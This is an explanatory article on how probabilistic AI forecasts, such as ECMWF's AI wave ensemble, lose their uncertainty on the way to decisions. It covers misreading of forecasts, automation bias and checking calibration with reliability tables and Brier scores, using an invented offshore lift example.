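# When probabilistic AI forecasts are read as certain: automation bias and false confidence in high-stakes decisions

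## What a probabilistic forecast says, and where the probability gets lost

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for several possible outcomes instead of naming one. For example, it might give an 18% chance of waves above two metres, where a single-number forecast would give a wave height of 1.6 metres. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems forecast things such as wave heights, lengths of hospital stay and machine failures, and the available evidence nearly always fits more than one outcome. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) concludes that forecasts should be probability distributions. He also lists reasons why single numbers persist, including market mechanisms, reporting requirements and tradition.

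People and organisations often act on a forecast as if it were a fact. A crane crew, ward manager or maintenance planner who does this has false confidence, meaning they are surer of the outcome than the forecast warrants. Most of the time this does no visible harm because the likelier outcome happens, but an outcome with an 18% chance still happens slightly more often than rolling a six on a die.

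### An offshore lift

In an invented example, a contractor plans to lift a heavy module from a barge onto a platform at sea. The lift is safe if the significant wave height, roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves, is no more than 2.0 m. An AI weather model has produced 50 forecasts of that height for the planned morning. Their median is 1.6 m, 90% lie between 1.1 and 2.4 m, and nine of the 50, or 18%, exceed 2.0 m. The screen in the contractor's office shows only the median, "1.6 m".

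The intergovernmental European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) now produces forecasts of this kind. On 12 May 2026 it upgraded its AI ensemble, which consists of 50 slightly varied runs and one unvaried control run, and added significant wave height to the outputs. ECMWF runs the ensemble four times a day, with forecasts in six-hour steps out to 15 days, according to its product description, *AIFS forecast*. These forecasts are likely to be good. *Representing ocean wind waves in ECMWF's AIFS* (Hahner, Bidlot and colleagues, 2025) reported that a prototype gained about a day of accuracy in wave height over the centre's physics-based model at medium range.

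An *ensemble*, such as the contractor's 50 runs, is a set of model runs whose spread shows how uncertain the forecast is. According to *Improve operational decisions with longer range forecasts*, from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, forecasters construct the runs to be equally likely, so the share of runs that contain an event is taken as its probability. Nine runs in 50 give a probability of 18%.

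A *point estimate*, like the 1.6 m on the screen, summarizes a range of possible outcomes as a single number, usually their mean or median. A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain the outcome a stated share of the time. If 90% intervals like 1.1 to 2.4 m are reliable, the height of the sea should fall outside them on about one morning in ten.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated system gives an 18% chance of waves above 2.0 m on each of a hundred mornings, the waves should exceed that height on about 18 of them. No single morning can confirm or refute the figure. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), a paper on how to train an AI ensemble, gives a related condition for the spread of the runs. On average, their standard deviation should match the root-mean-square error of their mean. If the runs are closer together than that, the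 ensemble understates its own uncertainty.

### Misreading the forecast and trusting it too much

Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, use the term *deterministic construal error* for mistaking an expression of uncertainty for a statement about one definite outcome. A supervisor makes this error by reading a wave forecast of "1.1 to 2.4 m" to mean that the waves will build from 1.1 m at breakfast to 2.4 m by noon. Joslyn and Savelli write that evidence for the error is growing, but few experiments could detect it directly because most tell participants at the outset that the picture shows uncertainty.

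*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. The barge crew would make an error of omission if they never looked at the wave buoy because no alarm had sounded, and an error of commission if they lifted on a green light despite a heavy swell in plain view.

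Misreading and over-trust often occur together, and an observer could hardly tell them apart when the screen shows "1.6 m", because the crew lifts in either case. But each can occur alone. A supervisor who takes 1.6 m as certain but checks the buoy anyway has misread the output without over-trusting it. Another may read the 18% correctly but over-trust it, never asking whether the waves exceed the limit on 18% of such mornings or on 40%. Kahn and her co-authors describe a case of nearly pure over-trust, the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The system was not AI, and its output was a definite sum of money, so there was no probability to misread. A better display of uncertainty would have done little to help the sub-postmasters, and it may do just as little for a crew that has stopped checking.

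Trusting forecasts less can also be a mistake. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* tells forecasters not to simply follow model guidance, but it also warns that "a good forecast that is not trusted is a worthless forecast". The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

### From the model to the decision

The 18% can disappear during training, before the model makes any forecast. Developers train a forecasting model by minimising its error on past cases, and *AIFS-CRPS* notes that the first generation of AI weather models used the mean squared error. If x is the forecast and Y the uncertain outcome, the x that minimises the expected value of (x − Y)² is the mean of Y. Suppose a storm is equally likely to reach the site and bring waves of 2.6 m or to miss it and leave waves of 1.0 m. A forecast of either 2.6 m or 1.0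 m has an expected squared error of 1.28, while a forecast of 1.8 m has one of 0.64. Training therefore favours 1.8 m, which matches neither scenario and is below the limit, even though the chance of exceeding the limit is one half.

Absolute error would favour the median instead of the mean, and the two can be far apart. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, the median is less than half the mean. A buyer who ranks forecasters without saying which of the two to report could badly misjudge them. On absolute error, a forecaster who always answered 0.05 narrowly beat one who knew the true process and reported its mean.

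In weather models, the pull towards the middle appears as blur. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, notes that the mean of many atmospheric states is not a realistic state, so a forecast can score well and still depict weather that could not occur. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes increased blurring as an inevitable result of minimising squared error over lead times of up to 72 hours. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) traces the smoothness to a training objective that "rewards predicting the middle of the distribution". Hahner and her co-authors also saw some of this smoothness in their wave heights at longer lead times.

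Running several such models side by side is only a partial remedy, because, according to *AIFS-CRPS*, the resulting ensembles tend to have too little spread. If the contractor's 50 runs came from that kind of system, the real chance of exceeding 2.0 m would probably be above 18%. The newer remedy is to train on the whole distribution. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes injecting random noise into the network and training it, with a small group of runs at a time, to turn that noise into a realistic range of outcomes. *AIFS-CRPS* scores the runs with a loss based on the continuous ranked probability score,

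CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no higher than x, y is what happened, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. A forecast does badly on this score if its centre is off, and also if its range is too narrow or too wide. So training need no longer discard the probability, provided the contractor's supplier takes the ensemble. ECMWF still runs a single-forecast version beside it, and when ECMWF (2025) first put the ensemble into operation it told users that the full range of scenarios was worth much more to them, accurate as the single forecast was.

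Averaging can lose important information from even a well-made ensemble. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* describes a forecast in which every run contains an intense low with gales, each in a slightly different place. The average of those runs is a shallow, spread-out depression with weak winds. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting*, the ensemble mean is still generally more accurate than the control run beyond the short range. It is therefore useful for estimating roughly how high waves will be, but it is a poor guide to whether they will stay under 2.0 m. The same guide warns against underestimating the risk of extreme weather from the mean, and recommends showing the mean together with the spread.

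*Anomalous Behavior in Weather Forecast Uncertainty* (2025), drawing on a 2023 literature review by Ksciuk and colleagues, reports that ensemble forecasts are "frequently post-processed or reduced to deterministic averages" before the algorithms that plan ships' courses and speeds use them. The study compared two plans for each of eight North Atlantic voyages between Norfolk and Rotterdam, one based on the mean forecast of wind and waves and the other on the upper end of a 90% interval. The plans based on the upper end took 3–7% longer, mostly because the ship slowed down in areas where the forecast was uncertain rather than going around them. With the interval, the algorithm accepted forecast waves of 5–6 m at 48 hours' notice but avoided the same forecast at 144 hours, when the uncertainty was greater. A rule that uses only the mean could not distinguish the two forecasts. The intervals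 came from comparing successive forecasts for the same moment, not from a true ensemble. The routes were also computed rather than sailed, so the study shows that the planning rule is more cautious but doesn't measure its effect on accidents.

Cautious routing also burns more fuel, which is probably part of the appeal of planning on the average forecast. *Ensemble-based ship weather multi-objective route optimization* (2026) found that, on its longest voyage, planning on the ensemble mean gave the lowest average consumption, about 474 tonnes, compared with about 505 tonnes for a worst-case strategy.

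The screen in the contractor's office shows only the median, which hides how much the 50 runs vary. If all 50 runs lay between 1.5 and 1.7 m on another morning, none would be above the limit, but the screen would still show "1.6 m". The crew could not tell that morning from the one with nine runs above the limit.

Rounding does less damage but can still mislead. The decimal in "1.6 m" suggests a precision of ten centimetres, while the 90% interval is 1.3 m wide. Rounding can also erase a small probability. If one run in 50 produces an event, the forecast probability is 2%, which a display that rounds to the nearest ten per cent shows as zero. Even an event that appears in none of the 50 runs could still happen, because 50 runs can't reliably catch rare events.

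A green or red light removes the number as well. If the light compares the median with the limit, green means only that at least about half the runs stay within 2.0 m, and the chance of exceeding the limit could be anywhere from zero to 50%. The problem arises when the colour replaces the runs. The Met Office illustrates its advice with a chart that keeps both, shading likely calm spells green, for a wave limit of 3.5 m, behind the individual runs, so that a planner sees the suggestion and the spread together.

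Then somebody writes to the manager: "Waves 1.6 m tomorrow, within limits." *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which proposes standards for forecasts sent to smallholder farmers, asks providers to submit the actual messages for review, because they may differ from the model's output. A model's full set of probabilities can show skill in testing even if the single number drawn from them has little or none, so the number needs its own test. Advice also needs its own evidence. "Within limits" is a kind of advice, and the wave model's accuracy does not show that the advice is sound.

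A language model may well write that message now. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) collects earlier findings on how such models express probabilities in words. Ulmer and colleagues (2025) found that the models tend to favour decisiveness over hedging, and Harsha and colleagues (2023) found that their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of the accompanying explanation. Those results come from older models, and the 94% may not carry over to current ones, but it takes little effort to check whether a model has dropped a "possibly".

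Managers also ask for a single number. The economist Charles Manski, in a VoxEU column, retells a story in which an adviser gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Many consultants have told Manski that their clients cannot cope with anything but a single number. They may be underrating their clients, since Joslyn and Savelli cite a good deal of experimental evidence that lay people decide better with numerical probabilities than without them.

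The last step is a permit form with one line on the weather, where the supervisor marks whether the forecast is within limits, yes or no. The Met Office says most offshore companies rely on single-value forecasts because these give a simple yes or no. Some loss of detail is unavoidable here, since the crane either lifts or stays where it is. The contractor can still choose the decision threshold, which is the probability above which it calls off the lift. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a failed lift and of a lost day. A supervisor who fills in the form by comparing 1.6 with 2.0 has in effect set the threshold at about 50%, which few contractors would choose for a heavy lift if asked. After the supervisor ticks "yes", a later reviewer cannot recover the nine runs unless somebody archived them.

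## Why people read a probability as a certainty

Even if the contractor's screen had shown the whole forecast, with the 90% range and the 18% chance of waves above the limit, the supervisor could still have read it as a definite statement of what the sea would do. Most of the evidence on this kind of misreading comes from studies that asked people what conventional weather forecasts meant. AI forecasts use the same kinds of ranges, coloured maps and percentages, so the findings probably apply to them too, though the exact error rates may differ.

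### The temperature bracket

Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn came across the deterministic construal error by accident. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* (2013) reports three experiments in which people estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions, such as issuing a freeze warning. Some participants saw only single forecasts of the day's high and the night's low. Others also saw an 80% prediction interval around each forecast, drawn as a bracket with the single forecast in the middle. A prominent key defined every number.

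The researchers then asked for the most likely temperature. The right answer was the middle of the bracket, but according to Joslyn and Savelli's 2021 review, 36% of participants gave the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. They had mistaken the range of possible temperatures for the difference between day and night temperatures. This affected their decisions. Suppose the best forecast for the night was 35°F and the bracket ran from 30 to 40°F. Someone who made this error would expect 30°F and prepare for a frost that the forecast made fairly unlikely.

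Savelli and Joslyn first attributed the error to their own drawing. They tried broken lines in place of solid ones, and a bar with blurred, transparent ends, both of which visualization experts recommend for showing uncertainty. They turned the bracket round so that the best forecast came first, moved the key inside the forecast, and added a line from the daytime high to the night-time low to give the daily swing its own symbol. People still made the error. Some made it even with a version that had hardly any drawing and gave the best forecast followed by a plus-or-minus figure. The only temperature shown in that version was the correct answer, so participants had to add or subtract to reach the wrong one.

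When the same interval appeared in words and numbers alone, 94% of participants correctly identified the high and the low, and they trusted the forecast as much and used it as well as people who saw the bracket. Joslyn and Savelli suspect that a picture makes a forecast seem more concrete, or that people decide at a glance what it means and ignore the key. Misreadings of the plus-or-minus version don't fit this explanation well, because that version had hardly any picture.

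The 36% error rate is specific to this display. Weather websites often show a high and a low side by side, so participants could easily mistake the display for that familiar format. A range of repair dates doesn't resemble a familiar format in the same way, so its error rate could be quite different. Practice also seems to help, since people in a later study of the same bracket made the error less often after their first trial. Hearing an experimenter read the key aloud beforehand made no difference.

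### Colours and cones

Expertise only partly protects against this mistake. Joslyn and Savelli describe a 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues in which professional weather forecasters looked at a chart whose shades of red and blue showed the probability of more than 0.01 inch of rain. A third of the forecasters thought a more intense colour meant more rain. That rule usually works, because a stronger colour on ordinary rain and heat maps does mean more rain or heat, but on this chart it could lead a forecaster to mistake a near-certain drizzle for a downpour. Gerst and colleagues (2020) showed temperature outlooks to expert users in emergency management, agriculture, water and energy. Grey stood for a probability of near-normal temperatures, but almost half of the users thought it meant normal temperatures.

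*How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) still lists the deterministic construal error among the known misreadings, and notes that even experts confuse confidence intervals with standard error bars.

The best-known example is the hurricane cone, the funnel on American forecast maps that widens along a storm's predicted path. The National Hurricane Center, which issues it, defines it as the probable track of the storm's centre. Forecasters place a circle at each forecast time, large enough to contain two-thirds of their errors from the previous five years, and the cone is the area these circles sweep out. The circles have the same radii for every storm in an ocean basin that season, regardless of the storm's size. The Atlantic cone shrank by about 4–8% between 2025 and 2026, which reflects the record of forecast errors.

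Many people nevertheless think the cone of uncertainty shows a growing storm. Evans, Broad and colleagues surveyed 2,847 Florida residents online for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic*. Of these, 44% wrongly believed they could read the storm's size from the graphic. Another question found that 48% believed no damage was predicted outside the cone, and the same share believed the cone enclosed every possible path of the storm's centre. Only 18% answered all five questions about the overall graphic correctly.

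The questions were true-or-false, so someone guessing would be wrong half the time, and a 48% error rate could reflect either a widespread false belief or widespread confusion. Someone guessing every answer would get all five right only about 3% of the time, so the respondents did know something. The sample was better educated than Florida as a whole, but that may not have raised scores, since people with more education gave fewer correct answers about the overall graphic.

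Controlled comparisons are more convincing. In several experiments that Joslyn and Savelli review, some people saw a forecast cone and others saw a set of possible tracks for the same storm. Those who saw the cone tended to expect a larger and more damaging hurricane. The separate tracks reduced this error, but people still expected more damage when one of the randomly placed lines happened to cross their location. A supervisor looking at a chart of 50 wave forecasts could make a similar mistake by picking out one line and treating it as the forecast.

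Redesigning the cone has had mixed results. In 2024 the National Hurricane Center developed a version that adds inland watches and warnings. According to Florida State University's *FSU study finds new hurricane graphic helps people identify watch areas*, this version helped people in Florida and Georgia find the areas under a watch, but not those under a warning, and it didn't change their perception of risk. Elizabeth Ray, who led the study, said that the habit of mistaking a wider cone for a bigger storm "can be hard to shake". The National Weather Service (2026) has since introduced an experimental cone based on the 90th percentile of past errors along and across the track, whereas the standard cone uses the 67th percentile of total error. Fewer storms should stray outside the new cone, but people can still mistake its edge for the edge of the storm.

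Gina Eosco, a federal weather official who has long studied how people interpret the cone, takes a more favourable view. PreventionWeb quotes her as saying that the public perceives it as "an area of concern", a sign to keep monitoring the forecast. That is sensible even if they can't explain the graphic. The danger is greater for people just outside the cone, who may stop monitoring. Direct correction seems to help. In an experiment by Boone and colleagues (2018), described in the 2021 review, fewer people read storm size from the cone after being told that its width "tells you nothing" about size or intensity.

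### A 30% chance of rain

People can misread a percentage even when it is stated in plain words. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues surveyed 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens in autumn 2002 about what such a forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in three cases out of ten. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that meaning from a list of three. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region. Under both wrong interpretations, rain is certain and only its timing or location is uncertain.

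Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, asked a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany nearly the same question, and most also chose the time or the region.

Gigerenzer and colleagues largely blame the forecasts for the misunderstanding. When a forecast gives only a probability for a single event, people have to guess what it is a percentage of. Several respondents thought a 30% chance of rain meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. The paper also describes a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many of them thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. When he instead told patients that three to five out of every ten had such a problem, they seemed more at ease. A maintenance planner who hears that a pump has a "30% chance of failure"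 could be just as confused without knowing whether that means three in ten similar pumps will fail, and over what period.

The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes experiments by Joslyn's group in which participants were significantly less likely to make an error if the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of no rain" is hard to read as rain for 30% of the day. Even so, only 52% of the students across the three versions tested knew that the forecast did not describe how long or over what area it would rain.

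Misunderstanding a rain forecast may hardly affect whether people take an umbrella. Gigerenzer's team asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took one on an hour's errand. The average was about 56% among those who understood the forecast, 54% among those who thought it referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to the region. The five-point gap is small, but the survey did not test decisions with higher stakes.

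### Why the definite reading is attractive

Joslyn and Savelli attribute the error to people saving mental effort. Using a probability means keeping several outcomes in mind, along with how likely each is, while a definite forecast requires only one outcome. Psychologists use the term *attribute substitution* for answering an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. In the contractor's office, the question "How high will the waves be?" replaces "How likely is each of these wave heights?"

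Past experience makes it easier to read a probability as a certainty. Most forecasts the public has seen gave a single value, and many coloured risk scales deliberately combine how likely an event is with how severe it would be. The media have reinforced the habit in some countries. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists in Italy turn forecasters' percentages into "it will rain" or "it will not rain".

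Having to choose one course of action encourages the same shortcut, because it gives people a practical reason to settle on one outcome. Joslyn and Savelli think this is a reasonable strategy most of the time. It fails when the less likely outcome should determine the decision, as when planning a heavy lift with an 18% chance of dangerous waves.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiments support some better than others. Expectations from weather websites are unlikely to be the whole cause of the bracket error, because an extra line marking the daily temperature swing didn't reduce it. The success of "70% chance of no rain" fits the mental effort explanation better, since readers no longer have to supply the second outcome themselves. People also improved after one trial, which suggests they can abandon the shortcut once they have had to use the forecast to answer a question.

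### Why most experiments miss the error

Experimenters usually tell participants that a chart shows uncertainty, and their questions can also reveal this, for example "What is the chance that the temperature falls below freezing?" People who see the same chart on a website or in a control room don't get these hints.

Savelli and Joslyn caught the error only because they asked for a definite quantity, the most likely temperature, which left participants free to misread the bracket. Their 2021 review recommends starting with an open-ended question about what a picture means. Each person should also see only one format, because someone who has worked out that one chart shows uncertainty will carry that knowledge over to the next. Many favourable results for uncertainty displays therefore come from people who already knew that the display showed uncertainty, which ordinary users may not notice.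 Such studies can show how well people use a probability once they have recognised it, but not how many would recognise it unaided.

Asking people whether they understand a forecast doesn't show whether they do. For *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones* (2025), Eicher, Halperin and colleagues gave 1,058 Florida residents either the standard hurricane cone or one of four new graphics with added probabilities. On a five-point scale, people rated their own understanding of the cone at 3.98 on average, compared with 3.60 to 3.81 for the new graphics. Yet many respondents in the survey by Evans and colleagues misread the same kind of graphic as the cone. People may mistake familiarity for understanding. Nearly 90% of respondents in a second survey by Eicher's team wanted at least some percentages in their forecasts, so the lower ratings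 for the new graphics don't mean that people dislike numbers.

### From misreading to not checking

Somebody who reads a forecast correctly may still stop checking it. According to Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), the aviation industry first recognised over-reliance in the late 1980s. Mosier and colleagues later coined the term *automation bias* in work on accidents where pilots had relied too heavily on flight management systems. In Mosier and colleagues' account, the automated suggestion is a mental shortcut that replaces looking for information.

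In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Participants who had only the instruments did better at monitoring. Those with the computer missed events when it failed to alert them (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them (errors of commission).

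High reliability contributes to the problem because checks so rarely find an error. A planner who has checked fifty forecasts and found nothing wrong has some reason to skip the next check. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, became so comfortable while testing the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system in 2016 that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. In the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, the same year, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Trust may also carry over from one system to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system began with some trust in other systems that might be less capable.

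A heavy workload leaves less time to look for contrary evidence. NHS Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* lists time pressure and a clinician's lack of confidence in the task as possible reasons for accepting AI advice uncritically. Interviewees gave the example of a tool that flags serious cases for radiologists to report on first. A human still reads every image, but a reader under pressure may come to treat a missing flag as a sign of low risk. The guidance draws on interviews and earlier literature, so it explains how clinicians might make this mistake but does not measure how often they do.

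Responsibility can also become unclear. Kahn and colleagues write that people affected by automation bias delegate more responsibility to a system than its design allows. When several people handle a forecast, each can also assume that someone else has allowed for the uncertainty. The forecasting company might expect the contractor to add a safety margin, while the contractor's office thinks the forecast already includes one and the supervisor trusts the office. The 18% can then go unexamined without anyone being careless.

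Mikhaylova and colleagues offer a more mathematical explanation. They argue that over-reliance is a form of *base-rate neglect*, which means ignoring how common an event is in general when judging a particular case. Suppose an AI system flags machines that it expects to fail within a month. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged machine will fail is

P(failure | flag) = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

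where p is the base rate of failure, r is the share of failing machines that the system flags, and f is the share of sound machines that it flags by mistake. In an invented plant with 1,000 machines, 2% fail each month, and the system flags 90% of the failing machines and 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 18 of the 20 failing machines, but also 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged machines, or about 16%, will fail. A planner who hears that the system "catches 90% of failures" and treats each flag as 90% certain has ignored how rare failures are.

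This account could explain why, in several experiments that Mikhaylova and her co-authors cite, people became less confident after working with an unreliable system but followed its suggestions as much as before. They may have been asking how good the evidence was instead of how likely the outcome was. Weak evidence would then make them less sure of their answer without changing it. The paper proposes a prototype to address this but reports no experiment with it, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

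Base-rate neglect also explains misreadings of yes-or-no flags better than misreadings of probabilistic forecasts. If a system gives a calibrated 16% chance of failure, that figure already includes the base rate, and a planner who lowered it because failures are rare would count their rarity twice. The planner should still check whether failures are as common at this plant as in the data used to calibrate the system.

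### When people expect errors, or abandon the forecast

Seeing a single number did not make people overconfident in forecasts, at least for everyday temperatures. Joslyn and Savelli found in earlier work that people who received single-value weather forecasts expected some error, and correctly expected more when the forecast was for further ahead. In the bracket experiments, participants who saw only a single temperature expected a wider range of outcomes than those who saw the 80% interval.

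Fleischhut and colleagues found the opposite for thunderstorms, where respondents strongly underestimated the forecast's uncertainty. They asked people to imagine ten summer days on which the forecast had predicted a thunderstorm for the next afternoon, and to estimate how many of those storms would arrive. They also asked how many of ten actual thunderstorms the forecast would have predicted a day ahead. The difference may come from experience, because it is easy to compare a temperature forecast with the day's weather but harder to keep track of the thunderstorms a forecast missed. People can know that forecasts are sometimes wrong without knowing how often. Most users of a new AI forecast of hospital stays or machine failures will have even less experience with its errors.

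Some people reject a system after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human. NHS Health Education England says that clinicians may likewise ignore alerts after too many false alarms or dismiss advice that contradicts their intuition. In one of the case studies by Kahn and colleagues, on the US Navy's AEGIS combat system, a bias against the automation caused harm.

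These findings seem to conflict with the experiments in which people kept following an unreliable system. The choice people faced may explain part of the difference. Dietvorst and his co-authors asked participants to decide in advance whether to rely on the algorithm or on a human for a whole set of forecasts. Giving up on an algorithm in general may be easier than rejecting a particular suggestion already on the screen.

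Reading a probability as a certainty can also lead people to abandon a good forecast. A supervisor who understood the contractor's 18% would expect the waves to exceed the limit now and then, but one who read "1.6 m" as a fact would think the forecast had failed whenever they did. After a few such mornings, that supervisor might stop using the forecast.

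## Checking what the model's output means and whether its probabilities hold up

The contractor's 50 runs give an 18% chance of waves above 2.0 m. Before anyone decides how to respond, someone should check what the 18% refers to and whether events the model forecast in the past happened about as often as it predicted. Both checks are mostly reading and counting, and neither requires access to the model's internals.

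### What the number is

A forecast given as one number may be a mean, a median, a single run of a model, a probability, or a score that only ranks cases. The mean and the median differ most when a few outcomes are extreme. If nine patients stay in hospital for three days and a tenth stays for 33, the median stay is three days and the mean is six, although no patient stayed six days. A bed manager estimating total bed-days for a hundred similar patients needs the mean, while a relative planning to collect one patient would do better with the median.

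Even specialists compare numbers that mean different things. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that many studies of extreme weather compare a single AI forecast with the high-resolution run of ECMWF's physics-based model. Users see both as a temperature for a particular place and hour, but the AI forecast estimates the mean of the possible temperatures, while the physics-based run shows one possible course of the weather, which may overshoot an extreme or miss it.

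A maintenance system might give a pump a score of 0.8. If the supplier has shown only that pumps with higher scores are more likely to fail, the 0.8 is just a ranking score, since halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged. A planner can read 0.8 as a probability of failure only if about 80 in 100 pumps with that score fail within a stated period.

A probability also has to refer to a clearly defined event. According to ECMWF, its AI ensemble gives no information between the six-hour steps, so a run with 1.8 m waves at 06:00 and 12:00 could have exceeded 2.0 m at 09:00 without the output showing it. If the lift takes all morning, the relevant event is waves above 2.0 m at any time that morning, which is at least as likely as waves above 2.0 m at one particular hour, and usually more likely. In a hospital or a factory, the more common mistake is using a model on a population it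 wasn't built for. For example, a length-of-stay model built on planned operations may predict stays poorly for emergency admissions.

### Comparing past forecasts with what happened

Suppose the supplier reruns its model for 200 past mornings, spaced at least three days apart so that one storm isn't counted many times. The contractor then compares the forecasts with measurements from the wave buoy at the site.

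The test must use only mornings that the model did not learn from. ECMWF fine-tuned the current version of its AI ensemble on data from 2018 to 2024, so a storm from 2023 would be an unfairly easy test. Language models that search the web have a similar problem, because a search about a past event can return pages written after it. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a retrospective test in which a system scored slightly better than expert human forecasters, but 1.65% of the search results contained leaked information.

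A forecast's score can also depend on which record of the weather it is checked against. Researchers often use a gridded reconstruction of past weather, and there is more than one. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat over land in 2022 in one such dataset and 795,818 in another, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues found in *Beyond the record* (2026) that switching between the same two datasets could reverse the ranking of models. The contractor is better off checking forecasts against the buoy, since the crane will be working over the sea at the site.

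A *reliability table* groups past forecasts by their stated probability and compares the number of events expected in each group with the number that happened. The expected number is the sum of the stated probabilities. The contractor's (invented) table looks like this:

| Stated chance of waves above 2.0 m | Forecasts | Expected exceedances | Observed exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 90 | 3.6 | 6 |
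| 10 to 20% | 50 | 7.5 | 14 |
| 20 to 50% | 40 | 13.2 | 17 |
| Above 50% | 20 | 15.0 | 13 |

Tomorrow's 18% forecast falls in the 10 to 20% row. The 50 forecasts in that row averaged 15%, so about 7.5 of them should have come true, but 14 did.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the 14 exceedances. If each of the 50 mornings had a 15% chance of high waves, independently of the others, the number of exceedances would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 2.5. The probability of 14 or more would then be about 1.3%. A result this unlikely would turn up more often if the contractor had searched the table for its worst row, but the contractor chose this row because tomorrow's forecast falls in it. The 15% also has to be the average of the actual forecasts in the row. If all 50 had been 20%, the expected number would have been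 ten, and 14 or more would have occurred by chance about 11% of the time.

*Coverage* is the share of prediction intervals that contained the outcome. The supplier kept 90% intervals for 100 of the mornings, and 71 of them contained the observed wave height. If the intervals were reliable, about 90 would have, with a standard deviation of 3. A shortfall this large, more than six standard deviations, would happen by chance about once in ten million tries. The forecast runs evidently differ too little from one another.

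The waves exceeded 2.0 m on 14 of the 50 mornings with forecasts like tomorrow's, or 28%. The contractor should therefore plan on a probability nearer 28% than 18%. The 28% is itself a rough estimate, because 14 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 17 to 42%.

The intervals probably need the same kind of correction. The runs put 90% of the probability between 1.1 and 2.4 m, which leaves about a 5% chance of waves above 2.4 m if the remaining 10% is split evenly. But the actual wave height fell outside 29 of the 100 past intervals. If it was too high in half of those cases, the chance of waves above 2.4 m is closer to 15%, nearly as much as the runs gave for waves above 2.0 m. The contractor should count the high and low misses separately, because a sea calmer than forecast doesn't endanger the lift.

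### Why a calibrated forecast can be useless

The *Brier score* sums up a set of probability forecasts in one figure. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 18% forecast adds 0.03 to the sum if the waves stay low and 0.67 if they don't. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, notes.

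Squaring the error gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that absolute error instead rewards a forecast of 0% for any event with a chance below one half. A forecaster who believed the 18% would get a better expected score by reporting 0%.

Taking each row of the contractor's table at its average forecast, the Brier score is 0.157. This means little without a comparison. The waves exceeded 2.0 m on 50 of the 200 mornings, so a forecaster who said 25% every day would have scored 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The gap between the two scores has a useful breakdown:

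0.157 ≈ 0.1875 − 0.037 + 0.007.

The model gains 0.037 by separating rough mornings from calm ones and loses 0.007 through miscalibration. The forecaster who always says 25% loses nothing through miscalibration, but those forecasts are useless to the contractor because they don't show which morning to book the crane. Despite its faults, the supplier's model is much more useful.

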